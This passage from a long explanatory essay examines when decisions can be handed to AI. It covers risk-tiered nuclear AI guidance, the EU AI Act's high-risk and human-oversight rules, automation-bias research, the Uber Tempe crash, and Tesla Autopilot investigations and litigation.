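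A machine that makes fewer errors overall can still do worse for some people. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of applicants in both a group of 8,000 and a group of 2,000, while a machine wrongly refuses 5% of the larger group and 15% of the smaller. With the machine, total errors fall from 1,000 to 700, but errors in the smaller group rise from 200 to 300. Testers can find and often correct such a gap if they know who belongs to the group, and the New York evidence shows that human decisions can be unequal too. A second hearing may help a defendant because two judges make different mistakes, but if every court uses one formula, a defendant it misjudges will get the same score everywhere.

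Some people would object even to a machine that was accurate and fair to every group, for example because they think a person is entitled to be judged by another person. Irlenbusch notes that resistance to AI can rest on principled concerns about agency, dignity or moral duty, so nobody should assume that it is a mistake. Defenders can reply that a ranking by risk leaves the moral choice to people. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could be used to reduce crime or to jail fewer people, and somebody has to choose between them. If elected officials make that choice openly, the formula only applies it, perhaps more faithfully than judges who each apply their own standard.

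The reply fails against people who reject the use of risk altogether. Dressel told Yale Scientific in an interview about bail that pretrial decisions "shouldn't be based on someone's risk" because nobody should lose their liberty without a fair trial. This objection applies equally to a judge who guesses at risk and a formula that calculates it. New York sided with Dressel on most nonviolent charges, and a more accurate formula would not have changed the principle.

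## The case for limiting delegation by what is at stake

Many regulators take a middle position between fear of AI and enthusiasm for it. They let organisations delegate freely where errors do little harm. Where errors are dangerous, organisations must either prove that the machine is good enough or leave the decision to a person. A court, for example, could let software order printer paper but refuse to let it decide who waits for trial in jail.

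The reasoning is partly about cost. Suppose a company's software wrongly pays one invoice in 200, and checking an invoice takes £1 of staff time. If the checker never misses an error, the company spends £200 on checks for each error it catches. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if errors cost more than £200 on average, or £400 if the checker misses half the errors.

High stakes also make it more important to know the error rate. If a wrong decision costs £50, it hardly matters whether the software errs once in 10,000 decisions or once in a million, because the expected loss is at most half a penny per decision. If a wrong decision costs £5 billion, the expected loss is £500,000 per decision at the higher rate and £5,000 at the lower one. A company can learn the error rate of invoice software by trying it out, but nobody should use trial and error to learn the error rate for £5 billion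 decisions.

### The nuclear regulators' grid

The nuclear regulators of Canada (the CNSC), the United Kingdom (the ONR) and the United States (the NRC) set out this position as a grid in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). This was the first time international regulators had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector, according to the ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector*.

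One axis of the grid is the significance of failure, meaning how badly safety or security could suffer if the AI went wrong, and the other is the AI's autonomy. The AI helps a person decide at the NRC's Levels 1 and 2, on the left of the grid, and makes the decision itself at Levels 3 and 4, on the right.

| | AI helps a person decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could seriously affect safety or security** | Region three, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
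| **Failure would have little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |

Developers may have the most freedom in region one. Systems further up the grid may face closer scrutiny, and those further to the right tend to leave people less time to respond to a fault. The regulators do not claim that the grid measures risk.

Failures are dangerous in both regions three and four, but the regions differ in whether anyone can verify the AI's output before it takes effect. If software proposes a new design for a backup cooling pump, engineers can spend months testing it. The regulators still want a robust check, because an unnoticed error could remain in the plant for years. If an algorithm adjusts a reactor from second to second, a person might be able to verify each adjustment in principle, but not in a reasonable time. The plant then depends on the algorithm working properly,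 or on sturdier equipment that limits the damage when it doesn't.

The time people have to check an AI's work does not always depend on who makes the decision. An AI that advises operators in a reactor's control room would seem to belong on the left of the grid, because the operators decide, but in an emergency they might have only seconds to judge its advice. An AI that chose by itself which valves to replace next year would belong on the right, although engineers would have months to check its choices. In both cases, the time available for checking seems a better guide than who decides, since someone who approves advice without being able to check it adds little protection.

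The regulators think the consequences of failure may sometimes be so severe that using AI would be "very challenging to justify". One reason is that nobody has a method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. Testing alone is not enough either, because a complex system has too many internal states to test. Earlier tests can also go out of date if the system keeps learning in use.

The regulators suggest relying on the equipment around the AI for safety, rather than on the AI itself. For example, a simple conventional device could block any AI output outside a safe range, so that even a strange output would do no harm. The case for AI is weakest where no conventional equipment could intervene. The regulators leave open the possibility that engineers will one day be able to verify AI well enough for such uses.

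Keeping people in charge can also be dangerous. Nuclear workers handle some radioactive material in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, and are exposed to radiation as they work. The regulators suggest that the risk of an AI damaging the cabinet may be negligible compared with the benefit of keeping workers away from it. A fair estimate of the stakes therefore has to include the harm that delegation would prevent.

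### Can anyone undo it, and how many cases share the fault?

The grid leaves out reversibility, one of the properties that Tomašev and his co-authors listed. Reversibility is separate from the size of the harm. Losing a family's only copy of its wedding photographs is a small harm by a nuclear regulator's standards, but it is permanent. A bank that mistakenly charges a customer £10,000 does more harm in monetary terms, but it can return the money the next morning.

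A decision can also be easier for the organisation to undo than for the person it affects. A benefits office can pay a wrongly refused claim three months late with interest, but by then the claimant may have lost their flat.

The stakes also depend on how many decisions one fault can affect. The nuclear regulators warn of "common-cause failure", in which the same AI system goes wrong at several reactors for the same reason. Suppose ten plants each run a program with a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The expected number of faulty plants is 0.1 whether they run the same program or different ones. If the programs are different and their faults are independent, the chance that all ten plants fail together is one in 100 billion billion. If all ten run the same program, the chance is one in 100.

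This makes little difference for small errors, and a shared program has the advantage that one repair fixes every copy. It matters much more for large errors. A country can cope with losing one power station because the others keep running.

### Four examples

The regulators drew the grid for nuclear sites, but it can also be used to compare more ordinary decisions.

A map app suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it, so the app belongs on the left of the grid. It falls in region one because a bad route makes the driver late, and the driver can usually turn round. A fault shared by thousands of drivers might block a village street, which is annoying but tolerable. An ambulance crew using the same app would have much more to lose, so their use of it would sit higher on the grid.

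An assistant told to clear an inbox decides for itself which messages to archive, delete or answer. It belongs on the right, and it starts in region two because most mistakes with newsletters do no harm. However, the user can't take back a reply or recover a message that the assistant has permanently deleted, and the lost message might be a court summons. The developer can lower the stakes by having the assistant move unwanted mail to a folder that keeps it for 30 days. Without such a folder, one faulty update to a popular assistant could destroy mail for millions of people overnight.

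Software that proposes a nuclear plant's maintenance schedule belongs on the left of the grid if engineers approve the schedule. Its height depends on what it schedules. Maintenance of emergency cooling pumps belongs in region three, because a missed fault could leave the reactor without cooling when it needs it. Maintenance of the turbine, which turns steam into electricity, seems to belong in region one. The plant can usually undo a bad schedule by restoring the inspections it cut, if someone notices in time.

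Suppose a plant replaced the fixed limits that trigger a reactor shutdown with a learned algorithm that decided when to shut the reactor down. The algorithm would act too fast for anyone to check and a failure could be catastrophic, which puts it in region four. Nobody could undo the damage to an overheated core, and ten plants with the same algorithm could all fail to shut down in the same dangerous situation. The plant could keep the old fixed limits as a backup, so that the reactor would shut down at those limits whatever the algorithm did. That would be much safer, but it would leave the algorithm with little to decide except whether to shut down earlier.

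### The turbine that was not a safety matter

The regulators' example shows how a choice in region one can become dangerous. A plant uses AI to analyse its turbine's maintenance data and find work it can cut. The turbine is not part of the reactor's safety systems, so a mistake seems to threaten only the plant's income.

Suppose the records show that inspectors found a fault in a valve on only one visit in 50, and the software proposes inspecting it half as often. An engineer checks the figures and agrees. The software makes similar proposals for other parts, each of them reasonable. Over the next few years the turbine wears a little more between inspections and begins to trip, or shut itself down, unnecessarily. A turbine trip can force the reactor to trip too, because the turbine is no longer taking the reactor's steam. Each reactor trip calls on the safety systems.

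A nuclear plant's safety systems very rarely fail, but the risk grows with the number of times the plant needs them. If a plant has one reactor trip a year and its safety systems fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed, the yearly chance of a dangerous failure is about 1 in 10,000. If the software causes three more trips a year, the chance rises to about 4 in 10,000, even though the safety systems have not changed.

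The regulators point out that existing engineering practices may not reveal such an effect. The engineer who approved each proposal checked whether the turbine data supported it, and it did. To see the danger, someone had to follow the consequences from the valve to the turbine, then to the reactor and its safety systems.

Plants could look for the harm afterwards by counting trips, but this would be slow. If trips happen at random, a plant that averages one a year will have two or more in about one year in four, so one bad year is weak evidence of harm. The plant would learn sooner by tracking wear on parts at each inspection, or by combining its figures with those of other plants that use the same software.

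Defenders of limiting delegation by the stakes can reply that the regulators did find the problem, by thinking carefully about what the turbine affects. This reply is good for a nuclear plant, which employs people to think this way, but weaker for most offices, which don't. And nobody can follow every consequence of every choice, so people who classify uses have to stop somewhere, and they may stop too soon.

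### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies the same position to the whole economy. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act divides AI into four classes by risk. It bans some uses, including social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk ones. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most AI falls into the minimal-risk class.

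A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or because of its purpose. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* sets out the eight sensitive areas listed in the Act, which include critical infrastructure, employment and access to essential services. A system counts as high-risk if it serves one of the listed purposes in one of these areas. Essential services include public benefits, so the list covers software that determines whether an authority grants, cuts or reclaims someone's benefits, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

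The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop or sell a high-risk system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy. Except in some policing and border cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

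Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but it does not generally require a person to make each decision. Checking whether people can actually step in is hard, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to it.

Under the Act, a system's autonomy affects how much oversight it needs, but having a human in the process does not take it off the high-risk list. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports this from the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, and explains that human involvement does not change what the system is for. On the nuclear regulators' grid, by contrast, adding a person who decides moves a system to the left. The EU's rule is harder to evade, because if a human approver were enough to escape the list, a company could hire someone to click on every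 recommendation, as the invoice clerk did.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates do not depend on the standards being finished, and companies should not count on another delay.

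The postponement shows a weakness in any rule that demands proof, since a company cannot supply it until someone has decided what counts as proof. The nuclear regulators have the same problem. They do not expect agreed standards for AI in their field soon, and are using existing nuclear standards as a starting point.

The new law also exempts systems already on sale. If a company first sells a recruitment program in November 2027, it may keep selling that program without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Lawmakers wanted to spare companies from rebuilding finished products, but this exemption also gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities come under a separate rule.

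### Who decides what is high-stakes?

Under the AI Act, the company that sells a system usually makes the first judgement. If its system is for a listed purpose, the company may still conclude that it poses no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds for doing so:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves work that a person has already finished
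- it looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them
- it only prepares for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The company must write down its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can demand to see those reasons.

Letting companies classify their own systems has advantages, because they know their products better than any official does and an authority could not keep up if it had to classify every program itself. But a company saves money whenever it concludes that its own system is not high-risk. Having to write down its reasons deters careless classification only if officials sometimes read them.

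The 2026 law also left more to the provider's description of its product. A part of a product can count as a "safety component" because of its purpose, and the provider decides what that purpose is. Lawmakers explained that software meant only for convenience or for optimising performance does not have a safety function. A provider could say this about the turbine software, whose purpose is to save on maintenance. The definition also covers any part whose failure endangers people, but it is hard to say whether the turbine software ever fails, because it does what its buyers wanted by finding maintenance that rarely turns up faults.

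The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which lists examples to go with the draft guidelines, puts AI that predicts maintenance needs for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The safety systems in the turbine example also keep working independently, but the plant needs them more often. The Commission may still be right about pipelines, where less maintenance might not put the same extra demand on the safety systems. However, the turbine example shows that independent safety systems are not enough to make a use low-stakes.

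Individuals and managers who choose what to delegate face a different problem. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes a "metaknowledge deficit", meaning that people are bad at judging the limits of their own knowledge. They therefore choose badly between making a decision themselves and handing it over. For example, someone who knows little about tax may think their tax return is simple and let an assistant file it.

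People may also judge the stakes only from their own side. To a benefits office, underpaying a claim by £40 is a small error, but the claimant may have needed that money for the week's food. If the office classifies its own software, it could honestly rate such errors as minor. The classification would be more reliable if claimants had a say in it or an outside body checked it.

### Is the sector a good guide?

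A sector label is clear in advance. A company that makes software for screening job applicants can see that employment is on the EU's list without estimating how much harm a wrong rejection does. A test based only on the stakes in each case would be more precise, but it would be harder to apply and leave more room for wishful thinking.

The Commission's examples from the electricity grid show that a label settles little by itself. Software that detects anomalies in the grid's data to support decisions, such as shutdowns, is high-risk. Software that detects anomalies and warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, because the warning is only one precaution among several. An engineer could have trouble telling the two products apart. The Commission also leaves out software that forecasts imbalances on the grid because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a malfunction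 could affect the grid's stability. Directness is a reasonable legal test, but the turbine software caused its harm indirectly.

Low-risk labels can mislead as well. Spam filters are a standard example of minimal risk, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* lists them beside video games. An assistant that clears an inbox does some of the same work but can also delete messages and send replies. The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system that carries out linked actions can count as high-risk if the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An assistant that opened job applications, scored them and sent the rejections could therefore count as high-risk, even if a recruiter thought of it as help with email. It would not count as high-risk merely because it might delete a court summons.

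Rating each tool separately also overlooks the skills that staff can lose as an organisation hands many small tasks to AI. The nuclear regulators address part of this problem by suggesting that plants keep a minimum level of qualification in jobs where AI helps. A plant would have to pay every year to maintain skills it hopes not to need, and a company with a safety regulator is more likely to do so than one without.

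## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

The European Union and nuclear regulators both count on people to notice when a machine goes wrong and step in. If people are bad at this, rules that keep a human in charge protect the public less than they appear to, and those who fear losing control have a stronger case.

Psychologists had doubts about human supervision long before modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London studied industrial plants where automatic controllers did the routine work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the controller and take over when it fails.

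Taking over needs skill, which fades without practice. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may have become a beginner. He also needs more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the plant when he has to take over. And he needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

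Bainbridge's most basic objection was that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a human can't judge which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for some mistakes, because spotting an error can be much easier than making the decision. A passenger who could never park a lorry can still see that it is about to hit a wall. Her objection has more force for the invoice clerk, or for a judge with a risk score, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

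### How attention fails

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people could watch for rare events, a problem that mattered to wartime radar crews. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They caught noticeably fewer after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for much more than half an hour when very little happens on the display. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

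A machine's mistakes are harder to catch when the machine is usually reliable. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh put volunteers in a simple flight simulator, where they steered and managed fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Volunteers caught about a third of that system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures. It is sensible for a busy person to stop checking something that always goes well, but they may then miss the time it goes wrong.

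Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in 1999, in another simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and relied on the instruments. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students took it about 65% of the time.

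Both experiments used volunteers on artificial tasks. Professionals do somewhat better, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

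### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a driverless system, but during tests an operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and intervene, much as in supervised driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

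| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away; the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
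| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle directly ahead; steering round is no longer possible, so a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Ends the hold, sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
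| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out which way she was moving. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

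Uber had added the one-second hold to keep the car from braking hard in response to the software's false alarms. The operator was supposed to intervene if needed during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began. After the hold, the software would brake at its permitted maximum only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch.

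The operator in the Uber crash broke the rules, but Uber had also given her a job that people are known to do badly. The investigators called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less when it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors had cameras that would have shown them what operators were doing, but they rarely looked at the footage.

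Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked, but in a separate track test by Thatcham Research, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed sharply.

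### Tesla's Autopilot

There is far more evidence from Tesla's Autopilot than from the single operator in Tempe. Autopilot is a supervised driving system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

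NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal collisions with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for at least ten. At motorway speed, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. In a larger set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

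These drivers had generally satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. The checks relied largely on whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, which a car can detect more easily than inattention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 earlier crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Four of the cars had given no attention warning.

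NHTSA also compared Tesla with other makers of supervised driving systems and called it an "industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to switch on and could be used in many places, but its checks on whether drivers were paying attention were weak. If a driver nudged the steering wheel to correct the car, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. This gave Tesla drivers a reason to keep their hands still. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" also encouraged too much trust.

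Crash records leave out the times when an attentive driver brakes soon enough to avoid a crash, so they show that supervision fails and how, but not how often. Tesla's own crash counts do not show the failure rate either, because its cars mostly report crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

### The recall, the verdict and Full Self-Driving

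In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars for a software update. Electrek (2024) notes that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's findings but agreed to add more warnings. Teslarati reported that the update would also suspend a driver's use of automatic steering after repeated inattention.

Four months later, NHTSA began to ask whether the recall update was enough. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 updated cars had since crashed, and that tests with the cabin camera covered found no difference in when the warnings began. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* explains that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the recalled cars had the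 update by January 2026, so any remaining weakness lies in the remedy and not in owners who ignored it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two thirds of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash on the driver and one third on Tesla. The car had run through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 while its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

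Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, also handles city streets, but despite its name, a driver must supervise it. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights and turned into the wrong lanes. The 58 reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a news agency story carried in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A driver who trusts the car to stop at a red light may have only a moment to notice that it isn't stopping.

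In 2026 NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation into Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. The cars rely on cameras, and software is meant to detect when the cameras can't see and alert the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the software did not do so in time in nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla improved the software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine. A driver who waits for an alert has no protection when the alert software fails.

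The crashes have continued. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports to the government. By November, federal records listed three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving reported as engaged, according to Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did.

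Tesla has begun running cars without a human supervisor. On 3 September 2026 it started commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals. That day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified them (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Driver inattention is no longer a problem in these cars, but it remains unclear whether they drive well enough alone.

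### When checking adds mistakes

Even an attentive supervisor can do harm by overruling the machine when it is right. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 1,000 errors. A reviewer then checks every decision, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the 99,000 correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 300 errors but introduces 990 new ones, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,690.

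The general condition is simple. Call the machine's error rate *e*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches *c*, and the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns *f*. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

which rearranges to

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

For this reviewer the right-hand side is 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3.2%, so the review does more good than harm only if the machine's error rate is higher than that. A reviewer who caught every error but still overturned 1% of correct decisions would reduce the total only from 1,000 errors to 990. If engineers cut the machine's error rate to 0.1%, the original reviewer would increase the total from 100 errors to 1,069.

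This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the original reviewer is worth having, because the 300 errors caught then outweigh the 990 wrong reversals. For example, failing to brake may kill someone, while braking needlessly annoys the driver behind. Human review can therefore be worthwhile in high-stakes work even where it isn't in routine work, but not if the reviewer catches nothing, which is roughly what happened in Tempe.

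Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of gains. The combination tended to beat both when the human was the better of the two, but adding the human tended to make results worse when the AI was better. People who know the task better may also be better at judging when to trust the machine.

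A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) shows that people may gain little from working with a strong AI system. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, and those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, although the researchers wrote its prompts carefully and gave it a tidy summary of each case, which patients don't provide. Companies have since released much more capable models, which makes it more likely that a reviewer's corrections will do harm on cases like these.

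Results differ greatly between designs, which the averages don't show. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, and hospitals sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, instead of sending every scan to two. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and about the same rate of false alarms. The radiologists still read scans themselves, with more effort on the riskiest ones, rather than watching the software for mistakes.

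### Rules that assume a good supervisor

Governments often write human oversight into law without asking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world that require people to oversee public bodies' algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, others stress that officials may overrule the software, and others demand that the person's involvement be "meaningful". Green argued that the research shows people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. He also thought the policies did harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm that the public would otherwise reject.

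Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. This is demanding, and an agency could fairly complain that nobody asks for such proof about the decisions its staff already make.

### The moral crumple zone

The human supervisor also tends to take the blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the legal and moral blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked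 the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the commentary afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

The Tempe case fits the idea fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB had named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing causes.

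The idea does not excuse the operator. Watching television at the wheel is wrong whoever designed the car, and a rule that excused her would give supervisors less reason to stay attentive. Elish's point is about who else should be held responsible. A company that can shift the blame for crashes onto its supervisors has less reason to spend money on helping them do the job well. The Benavides jury split the blame, which kept some pressure on the manufacturer to provide that help.

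### Designs that give the supervisor a chance

Bainbridge argued that the answer depends on how quickly a failure unfolds. If it takes several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and take over, provided they have kept up their skills by controlling the plant by hand each shift or practising regularly on a simulator. If it takes seconds, the response has to be automatic. A plant should not be built if failure would be unacceptable and no reliable automatic response is possible. On that view, Uber asked its operator to do what automatic braking should have done. Uber came close to agreeing when it resumed testing in December 2018, leaving Volvo's emergency braking on and removing the delay in its own system.

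Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system immediately alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Tracking gaze is better than checking for hands on the wheel, but it can't show what the driver is thinking about. Too many alarms can also cause what Ahmed and colleagues call "alert fatigue", in which operators start to ignore warnings. They note that detailed explanations of a machine's output can similarly overload the person reading them.

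Where there is time, an office can have its reviewers check only some decisions. In the worked example, suppose the software can pick out the 5,000 decisions it is least certain about, and that these contain 600 of the 1,000 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those, would fix 180 errors and introduce 44, leaving 864 errors in total. Checking 5,000 decisions instead of 100,000 would also give the reviewer 20 times as long for each, so the catch rate should rise. However, no reviewer would see the 400 errors that the software made with confidence. Checking a random sample of the remaining decisions would at least help estimate how many such errors there were.

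Reviewers may also do better if they record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because they can then compare the two. This costs nearly as much as having no machine, so it makes sense only where errors are expensive. Tomašev and colleagues accept that closely monitoring AI agents in critical work may cost more than employing a person to do the task.

Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the machine fail on purpose, because they would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags and then telling the screener it was a test. Screeners see threats often enough to stay in practice, and the airport learns what share of the inserted weapons each screener catches.

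### Evidence that would settle the question

Airports can therefore estimate *c* and *f* for their own staff, but few other organisations that rely on human oversight could do the same. A benefits office could plant known errors among the software's recommendations, remove them before they affected anyone, and count how many errors its staff caught and how many good recommendations they overturned. The test would need to run for months under a normal workload, because a fresh volunteer's performance in a one-hour experiment is a poor guide to that of a tired employee in the second year. Comparing the software alone, staff alone and the two together on the same cases would show whether the staff reviews were worth their cost.

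Human supervision is harder to test in cars, because nobody can put a pedestrian on a motorway as a test. Carmakers do have records of the moments when drivers took over, and independent researchers could replay these in simulation to estimate how many crashes the drivers prevented and how many they caused. Researchers could then combine these estimates with the number of crashes that drivers failed to prevent and the miles driven on similar roads to calculate a success rate for supervised driving. If drivers prevented most of the crashes that the software would have caused, regulators' reliance on supervision would look much sounder on the road than it does now.

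## Can a machine be shown to decide better than people?

A driverless car has no supervisor, which simplifies the question to whether it crashes less often than people do. Driving is measured better than any other life-and-death decision that people have handed over entirely to machines. Most of the measurements come from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

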